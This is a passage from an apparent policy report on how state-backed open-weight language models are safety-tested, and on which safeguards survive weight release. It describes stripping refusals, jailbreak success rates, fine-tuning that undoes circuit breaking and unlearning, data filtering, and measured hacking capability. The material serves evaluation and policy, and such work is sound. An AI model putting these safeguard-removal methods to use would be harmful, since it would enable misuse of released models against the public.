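- The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defence ministry, was to assess the model's overall risk.
- Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, was to find out how useful the model would be for hacking.

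Two of the three are public bodies in the same federal department. They are independent of the universities, though not of the Swiss state.

For the weapons tests, the team imagined a moderately skilled attacker working at home. Copies of the model without refusals produced realistic-looking instructions, but none that the reviewers examined was complete enough to make a weapon from or went beyond what is already on the web. Refusals were weaker in Serbian, but the team didn't think this changed its overall judgement, since the model could give little dangerous help in any language.

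The choice of attacker narrowed the test considerably. The team left out making biological weapons because it requires specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are hard to obtain and assemble. But a student or technician with laboratory access already has equipment and might lack only the knowledge. Xu and colleagues accept that such tests are important for the most advanced models but don't consider them a main concern for a medium-sized one. They may well be right. Spiez Lab, which specialises in these weapons, was well placed to check this, but the technical report doesn't attribute any finding to it.

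More evidence is available on hacking. Orange Cyberdefense found that the model was of limited use to attackers, and much less useful than other common open models. It also found that the model didn't follow required output formats reliably enough to automate an attack. The Cyber-Defence Campus also tested hacking, and the Apertus security team concluded that none of the findings increased the risk.

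The reviewers tested whether Apertus would help with sexual abuse, including abuse of children, using requests based on cases in published Swiss Supreme Court rulings. Apertus 1.5 refused these requests much more often than version 1.0. With its refusals removed, it was no more helpful than modified models of the same size that people can already download.

The test for propaganda was weaker. The reviewers asked the model for fake social media profiles, posts and short articles in several less common languages, and free online detectors recognised the results as machine-written. Few people run a post through a detector before believing it, so the result is weak evidence about whether the text would persuade anyone.

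The model also had problems in Serbian on two more tests. It consistently warned users about harmful health advice in the other four languages but not in Serbian. When reviewers asked about an invented lawsuit against a real person, it almost always rejected the premise, except in Serbian. The training text for Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, and a review in five can't show how the model behaves in the rest. Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, wasn't among the five, although the team had specially trained the smaller model to translate it.

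The team ran out of time before release to add INTIMA, a test of how models respond to people who seek emotional companionship from them. It also withheld the results of its manual tests on suicide and self-harm because it wasn't confident that the tests measured what they were supposed to.

### Limited capability as the main defence

Xu and colleagues think Apertus is safe to publish because its main defence against malicious use is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". Alignment here means the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and follow the charter. Anyone with the weights can undo that training, but an attacker gains very little by doing so if the model still can't provide useful help.

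This is a good argument for releasing the current version, and testing copies without refusals was the right way to check it. But that test only covers knowledge already in the model, and a determined group could add more by training it on specialised material. Testing for that requires harmful fine-tuning, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

The defence also gets weaker as the developers improve the model. Version 1.5 beats its predecessor on nearly every benchmark, and CSCS promises regular updates with "steadily expanding capabilities". Orange Cyberdefense's reassurance rests partly on the model's unreliable formatting, which the team has every reason to fix. The larger model's accuracy at calling software tools, which depends on correct formatting, has already risen from 58.0 to 70.1 percent between versions. Whether Apertus is too weak to be dangerous therefore has to be tested again for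 each new version.

The team made several of its judgements relative to other models. It passed the candidates on health advice and defamation, despite the failures in Serbian, because they did better than other common open models. Such comparisons are reasonable, but if every developer compares its models only with those already public, the accepted level of risk can rise with each release without anyone deciding that it should.

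### What outsiders can't check

The Swiss team has released its evaluation code along with the model's weights and many intermediate versions, so other researchers can repeat much of the standard testing. They can't repeat the manual review because the team keeps its criteria secret, on the grounds that they could help malicious users. The team provides the full review only on request.

The team could reasonably withhold the questions that draw the most information about weapons out of a model and still safely publish how many cases the reviewers tried, how they scored the answers and what result would have blocked the release. The technical report doesn't mention any candidate that failed the review, and an outsider can't tell whether all the candidates were harmless or the standard was low.

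The project also made the final decision itself, and none of the outside testers had a veto. Orange Cyberdefense reported its findings, and the Apertus safety team judged that they weren't serious enough to stop the release. There is no sign that the team acted in bad faith, and it did more than the law required. But the team belonged to a project that had put years and millions of processor hours into the model and wanted to publish it.

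The project was more open about a different set of outside checks. A month before release, 15 organisations with about 50 engineers and other experts tested whether the weights were ready for practical use. Xu and colleagues report that one of them, OnPrem.ai, found a faulty setting that let the larger model carry on after calling a software tool and invent the tool's answer. OnPrem.ai then confirmed that the team had corrected the setting. A short signed statement from each safety tester, covering what it tested and whether it agreed with the release, would give readers similar detail without revealing any dangerous prompts.

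### South Korea's national model project

South Korea formally evaluates the models it backs, but for a different purpose. In 2025, the science ministry launched a competition to develop Korean models that could rival the leading American and Chinese ones. It started with five teams and has been eliminating them in stages. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that four teams entered the second evaluation. They submitted LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom's A.X K2, Upstage's Solar Open2 and Motif Technologies' Motif 3.

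The ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations. Safety had no category of its own, but the assessors must have considered it to some extent, because the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. On 18 August, the ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated and that the other three teams would share about 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips for the next round.

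By then LG AI Research had already released the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0, on 31 July, under a licence that allows unrestricted commercial use. The ministry's evaluation therefore determined which teams would keep receiving state support, not whether LG's model was fit to publish.

Motif's elimination led to a dispute about transparency. Its model had scored 47 on a widely used index of AI capability, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked the ministry to disclose its detailed scores and criteria. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a final decision within 15 days. The public is unlikely to find out how much weight the experts gave to safety if even a contestant has to file an objection to learn how the ministry judged its model.

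The developers' own accounts differ a good deal. LG AI Research reported an average of 94.6 for K-EXAONE 2.0 on two safety tests, one covering Korean and international safety standards and the other covering politically sensitive situations involving Korea's neighbours and allies. It reported lower scores for three Chinese models: 89.0 for Qwen3.5, 71.3 for GLM-5.1 and 65.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Max. A good score means that the model behaves well as released. The announcement doesn't mention tests on modified copies or any outside safety tester. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, many more than Apertus, so limited capability is a less obvious reason not to run such tests.

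SK Telecom explained its safety training in more detail in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with 688 billion parameters. About 83,000 of the model's 9 million fine-tuning examples (0.9 percent) concerned safety. The developers sorted safety prompts into 50 combinations of subject and task, wrote a specification for each and discarded examples that were harmful or refused too much. Later in training, to reward safe and useful answers and not just refusals, they had another AI model score answers to hostile prompts on nine dimensions, including illegal activity, hate, bias and how informative the answer was.

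The company's evaluation covers six categories, none of which is safety: mathematics, Korean, code, science and knowledge, general ability, and agentic tasks, in which the model carries out work in several steps. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on the previous model, covers seven evaluation categories, which also don't include safety. A description of training shows what the developers intended, but without test results readers can't tell how far they succeeded.

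South Korea also has a government AI Safety Institute, which tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. In May it published a list of the models and the kinds of test, but not the results. The ZDNet Korea article *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that some in the industry think the institute was reluctant to expose a gap between foreign models and those in the national project. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the developer refuses. This exception makes it easy for developers to keep bad results private. The science ministry could remove it for the models it funds by requiring publication in its grant agreements.

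### BLOOM, SEA-LION, Salamandra and the Shanghai tests

Many public releases have involved much less safety work than Apertus. BLOOM came out in July 2022, months before ChatGPT made refusals familiar. Its developers measured social bias in English and French, published the results and restricted harmful uses in the licence, but they didn't train the model to refuse harmful requests. At the time, researchers worried more about prejudice and false information than about models helping with weapons, and BLOOM was probably too weak to help much with those.

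Two later public projects told users that they had not made their models safe. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. In its documentation for version 3, from 2024, it warned that the models had no safety alignment and that users should do their own safety training. The language tests for that version included a task on recognising toxic text, but a model that does this well may still write such text.

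The Barcelona Supercomputing Center published Salamandra the same year, as part of the work that led to Spain's ALIA models. It tested the model for social bias and described the chat version as a first demonstration that might produce harmful content because it had not been trained to avoid sensitive topics. Such warnings are honest and useful to a ministry or company with its own engineers, but they leave whoever downloads the model responsible for preventing misuse, including people who have no intention of doing so.

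Unlike the Swiss team, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute that publishes the Intern models, has set out levels of danger in advance. Its 2025 framework, written with Concordia AI, defines an early-warning level, at which developers should strengthen safeguards, and a "red line", at which they should suspend development or release. The laboratory then tested recent models from several developers for risks such as hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and self-replication. None crossed a red line, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had reached the warning level for biological and chemical weapons. Because the tests surveyed existing models, they don't show whether the laboratory would hold back one of its own.

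### Who could have stopped a release

The table compares the five releases whose developers' tests are described above, leaving out BLOOM as an older case.

| Release | Who tested it | What they tested | Could the tests stop publication? | What the developers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, Switzerland (2026) | The project, two federal bodies and a security company | Harmful requests, hazardous knowledge, bias, toxicity, and copies without refusals | Yes, but the project made the decision | Test scores and short summaries of the manual review, with the full review on request |
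| K-EXAONE 2.0, South Korea (2026) | LG AI Research and the science ministry | General ability and two safety tests | The ministry's result came after publication and decided state support | An average safety score |
| A.X K2, South Korea (2026) | SK Telecom and the science ministry | Six categories of ability, none of them safety | The ministry's result decided state support | Ability scores and a description of the safety training |
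| SEA-LION version 3, Singapore (2024) | AI Singapore | Language tasks, including recognising toxic text | No procedure described | Scores and a warning that the model had no safety alignment |
| Salamandra, Spain (2024) | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Language tasks and social bias | No procedure described | Scores and a warning about harmful content |

Five releases are too few to represent all state-backed models, and the two from 2024 may not reflect what those teams do now. LG and SK Telecom may also have done tests that their announcements didn't describe. But the records vary widely even among the three releases from the same summer. Apertus has by far the most thorough record, although it is the smallest of the three and received no special instruction from a regulator.

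No outside body had to approve the weights in any of these cases before they went online. South Korea could change this most easily, because the ministry already evaluates the models, supplies the chips and oversees the research institute that houses the AI Safety Institute. The ministry could require each team to submit its release candidate for safety tests, with and without refusals, and to wait for the results before publishing. Because the ministry also has a stake in the models' success, the AI Safety Institute would need to publish its findings, including unfavorable ones.

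The ministry can still do so. In August it had not settled the scoring for the third evaluation and planned to consult the remaining teams about it. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February and to start a separate 4.7 trillion won programme for frontier models in March 2027. If that programme produces frontier models and publishes their weights, its developers won't be able to rely on limited capability as the Swiss team does.

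## Outside tests: what government evaluators can establish about open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can test the model without asking permission. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), do this regularly. They have concentrated on the strongest open models, which come from Chinese companies, but the same methods would work on a Swiss or Korean model.

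### Testing downloaded weights

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre's staff downloaded it from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers they controlled. They never used Z.ai's service, so Z.ai couldn't see the questions or change the model partway through. To check their setup, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, since a much lower score would have suggested a mistake in how they ran the model.

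The staff then gave the model software tools and a fixed limit on how much text it could read and write, and had it work through tasks on its own. One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available points, compared with 40.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

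To test the American models this way, CAISI needed copies with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, which only the companies could supply. For open models, the main limit on testing is computing power. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* describes a notice in which NIST asked whether companies could quickly set up newly released open-weight models for CAISI to test. Most state-backed models are small enough to avoid this problem.

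Evaluators can test an open model freely only once its weights are published, when it's too late to stop the release. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before the planned release of its weights, while it was available only as a hosted service. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An evaluator can influence a release only if the developer hands over a candidate model, as the Swiss team did, or if the evaluator has the legal power to demand one.

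### How far open models trail at hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar scores and counted the months between their release dates. The gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before criminals can download similar abilities without safeguards.

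The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption. Eighteen suited a person with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older.

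The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. A model that has the necessary hacking skill may also stall because it loses track of a long plan.

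"Four to seven months" therefore combines results from two kinds of test and isn't a statistical margin of error. Matching open models to closed ones also takes judgement. UK AISI paired DeepSeek V4 Pro with a closed model five months older, but Import AI (2026), a newsletter, places DeepSeek's model between that one and GPT-5, which would make the gap five to eight months. UK AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models, since its staff made no special effort to improve their performance. But the simulated network has no defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-run company. The estimate covers only hacking and can't be applied to biology or other subjects.

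In the Kimi K3 test, the model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in this round, up from 21.4 percent in CAISI's earlier report. The increase is larger than the earlier report's margin of error, so details of the test setup seem to affect the scores.

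Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Ten runs are too few to establish the success rate, which could plausibly be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. If the rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). The average number of steps therefore understates the risk from a model that is cheap to run repeatedly. UK AISI put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

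Most state-backed models are much weaker than GLM-5.2. But if a government adapts a leading open model, its version could keep the original's hacking capabilities.

### One score from many tests

CAISI also combines results from different subjects into one ability score, using a method from school testing called item response theory. The method gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

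chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. At those scores, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. A single score can hide an unusual strength, since a model that is poor at mathematics and very good at virology could get an unremarkable total.

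CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed in advance to nine, including two that weren't public. On a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78. Public institutions also choose which of their results to report, so private tests by an outsider would be a useful check on them.

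| Open model | Evaluator | What the evaluator tested | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
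| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The two institutes matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model on hacking, using largely different tasks, which makes that result more credible.

CAISI's tests of safeguards are less informative about open models. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek models, NIST (2025) reported that the most secure one answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. GLM-5.2 did better and refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with jailbreaks. But it never refused to build an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI tried only prompts. A determined criminal could also remove the model's refusals, so CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

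### Ten languages and two open models

Testing a national model only in English would miss much of its use. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a common testing method by evaluators from eight countries and the European Union. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

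Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in one language each. An AI judge marked every answer as acceptable or not. People who knew the language then marked the answers too, and their verdict counted if they disagreed with the AI judge.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which, so a ministry couldn't use the results to choose between them. Answers were slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. On privacy, though, English answers were worse than those in several other languages.

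The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Human judgement was also difficult. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts meaningless. Each language also had few reviewers, and the reported results come from a single run.

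*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that tested models as agents in nine languages. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Testing a national model properly therefore still requires people who know the language and the local law, and the model's own country is the most likely place to find them.

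### Which state-backed models outsiders have tested

Few state-backed models have had an outside safety test with published findings. Apertus 1.5 comes closest, though the project wrote its own summary of the outside testers' findings. South Korea's AI Safety Institute tested Korean models but didn't publish the results. Researchers at Stanford University included BLOOM in HELM, a 2022 comparison of 30 language models that measured bias and toxic text as well as accuracy. For SEA-LION version 3 and Salamandra, the developers described only their own tests.

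The open models in NIST's list of CAISI news, which runs to December 2026, come from Chinese companies, and none is a state-backed public model. UK AISI's lag estimate covered two Chinese models. Testing the most capable models first makes sense, but it means no outsider has checked the safety claims of most public developers.

### When one government funds, releases and tests a model

The US Department of Energy combines all three roles. In August 2026, it announced a family of open-weight science models as "shared infrastructure for science" (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the company Arcee. Its models team also creates the benchmarks that test the models' safety, according to a department fact sheet. The department invites outside scientists to contribute tests and offers them early access, but its programme page names no independent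 evaluator who could object to a release (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026).

A conflict of interest can distort such tests without anyone lying. People who want to release a model can choose tests they expect it to pass, set the passing mark after seeing the scores, or keep a bad result private. As *Beyond the Binary* points out, developers share no common standard for when an advanced model is safe to release openly, so outsiders would struggle to spot a passing mark that was too low.

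One answer is to have a different department do the testing. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, could test the Energy Department's models. But both departments answer to the same president, who may want the project to succeed. CAISI also has a promotional role, since NIST (2026) lists supporting the adoption of American AI among CAISI's main tasks. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests reducing the government's stake instead. The government would set safety and performance criteria in advance, pay developers who met them and take no share in their companies. That would limit the financial conflict of interest, but officials would still want a national success to announce.

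Foreign evaluators have less reason to protect another country's project, and an international network of evaluators already has ten members (UK AISI, 2026). But evaluators test the models that worry their own governments, which rarely include a small Spanish or Singaporean one, and CAISI (2026) has said it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Members could agree to test one another's public models every year, but Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which both back open models, aren't members.

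A law could also make the evaluator independent, with its own budget, a head whom ministers can't easily dismiss and the right to publish without permission. Such a law would protect against changes like those in the United States, where the Commerce Secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. It has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes the evaluator as the industry's main point of contact in the government.

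Legal independence does little for an evaluator that can't run its own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of the network's members in three joint exercises. African teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, funding or access to models had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computers of its own, and no record shows it running a model in any of the exercises.

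This objection is weaker for small models. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used only about 20 hours of processor time on advanced chips for one speech recognition study. A statutory evaluator with a modest budget could test an 8-billion-parameter model, but would need much more equipment for the largest Korean models. Finding staff might be harder, since in a small country many of the people qualified to test the national model probably helped to build it.

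### Why a low score goes out of date

An evaluator measures what a model can do with particular tools, instructions and spending limits, all of which can improve after publication even though the weights stay the same. In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, a short instruction about how to format answers raised mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. Better agent software, which breaks a job into steps and checks the results, could also help an old model complete tasks it previously left unfinished.

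Further training can change much more. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a 50 percent improvement on Z.ai's internal coding test, and the headline of Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares its hacking ability with that of American AI. Anyone who treated the June score as a lasting limit would have badly underestimated the August model.

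Z.ai has skilled staff and a lot of computing power, which most criminals lack. But GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-funded company or a foreign government could have tried similar training. Small faults take fewer resources to fix, and an outsider could try to train away the unreliable formatting that makes Apertus 1.5 less useful to attackers.

Evaluators can account for some of this by fine-tuning a copy before scoring it and by retesting old models when better tools appear. To keep its results comparable over time, UK AISI used 70 of its 96 short hacking tasks in the July estimate. A public developer could ask for similar retests of every version people still download, including those it has replaced.

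## Experiments: which misuse controls survive publication of the weights

Fine-tuning can repair a published model's faults, but it can also undo its safeguards. How much fine-tuning that takes depends largely on when the developers added the safeguard. Researchers have measured this by training copies of a model on a forbidden subject and checking how soon the unwanted knowledge comes back. The safeguards that have lasted longest are those applied during training, so a public body has to decide on them long before it has a model to test.

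Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals that its developers trained into it. Refusal training comes late and leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge earlier, in pre-training. Researchers have tried to make finished models forget a subject, but others have repeatedly restored the knowledge with at most a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights. Data filtering instead removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it.

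### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of data filtering. A team from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all of the text and the others on versions without documents on the kinds of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

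The full filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms on a list that another AI model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. More than 91 percent of the text passes this stage. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then estimates whether each document the search catches is really about the dangerous topics. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search caught, 8.4 percent of the pre-training set. The full filter used less than 1 percent as much computing as training did.

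For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method, used after training, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. They tested all the models on the biology part of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge quiz that the Swiss team also used. They found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, so a score in the fifties may overstate what a model knows. So they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

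Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering until the researchers began fine-tuning the models on biology text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. For a public model, withstanding harmless fine-tuning may matter as much as resisting attackers, because a court that fine-tunes the model for legal drafting could otherwise remove a safeguard without noticing.

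Training on 300 million tokens is a small job. That is about 0.05 percent of the original training text, and the fine-tuning took roughly 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They suspect that an attacker's main obstacle is finding good training material, since even the fairly harmless WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. They haven't tested this, and a more skilled attacker might need less training than they did.

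The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered ones on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. But the strictest filter removed about one document in twelve, and the researchers accept that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. A hospital using a national model, for example, would want to know whether filtering had made the model worse at explaining infectious diseases. The models in the study were also weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers hadn't trained them to hold a conversation.

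### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

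The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the person needs the passage explained. The same weakness also helps legitimate users. For example, a virology laboratory could give a filtered public model its own papers and get most of the help it needs.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Earlier experiments removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, and some of the filtered models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small number of documents but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere. If they are right, a public developer can't expect filtering to prevent hate speech, fraud or propaganda.

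In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how far the biology result extends. They filtered individual tokens within documents and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models, which is encouraging for developers of bigger ones. They warn that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter correctly, but still consider filtering the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak.

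In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) at EPFL trained models on filtered text and also periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting text on an unwanted subject, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. To bring the resulting 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression makes the model somewhat worse on other text, but this trade-off improved as the models got larger. Jaggi co-leads Apertus, so the project has this expertise in-house, although a result at 1 billion parameters may not hold at 70 billion.

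Some developers of scientific models already rely on filtering their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, including humans, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. They did so before anyone had measured how easily others could restore the missing ability in such models. The study measures this by training protein models of several sizes. This is also relevant to government science models, such as the US Department of Energy's, because a safeguard that works for written facts may not work for genetic sequences.

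Tse and colleagues call controls applied before the weights exist "uniquely durable", but they add that nobody can reliably tell which training text produces which ability. The connection between text and ability was fairly direct for the biology in *Deep Ignorance*, but it appears to be much looser for hacking.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried removing dangerous material from the training of a far stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It published the weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material left in solved 90.5 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

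*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability kept rising as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and gets rewarded for success. It removed both from the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks. In the test, the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

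The effect of the data cuts is the difference between the score of 81 with them and 90.5 without them. The rise from 33.3 mostly reflects K3.1 Pro's extra training, so it doesn't show that removing the data had no effect. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points, and the cuts prevented 9.5 of those, or about a sixth. Percentage points slightly understate the effect near the top of the scale, since the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Even with the cuts, the model solves about four out of five such tasks, which makes it a capable hacking tool.

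The effect was probably small because repairing a large program takes much of the same understanding as breaking it, and Moonshot was trying to make the model better at programming. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, and *Deep Ignorance* found filtering least effective when the prompt contained the information a model needed.

The comparison provides much less evidence about filtering a strong model's training data from the beginning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the company made its cuts after pre-training, and the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. A proper experiment would require pre-training a model of this size twice, with and without the material, which very few organisations could afford. The finding that filtering works better in larger models comes from models less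 than a thousandth of the size of Kimi K3. Moonshot's comparison also does not measure how much fine-tuning would recover the missing 9.5 points. An attacker might not bother with fine-tuning, because Moonshot reports that another open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scores 85.7 percent on the same test.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, describes an outside test of the released model. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on one network in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Mythos 5, and refused none of the tasks. The institute didn't test exploit writing, so its results neither confirm nor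 contradict Moonshot's figures.

According to Maier, Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what AI can do in cyberattacks, and to stay behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The British result fits that aim. But this limit moves as closed models improve, so it permits the release of any hacking ability that a closed model had first.

### Worst-case testing

A developer who can't tell how long a safeguard will last can at least find out how dangerous the model would be without it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security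 competitions that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

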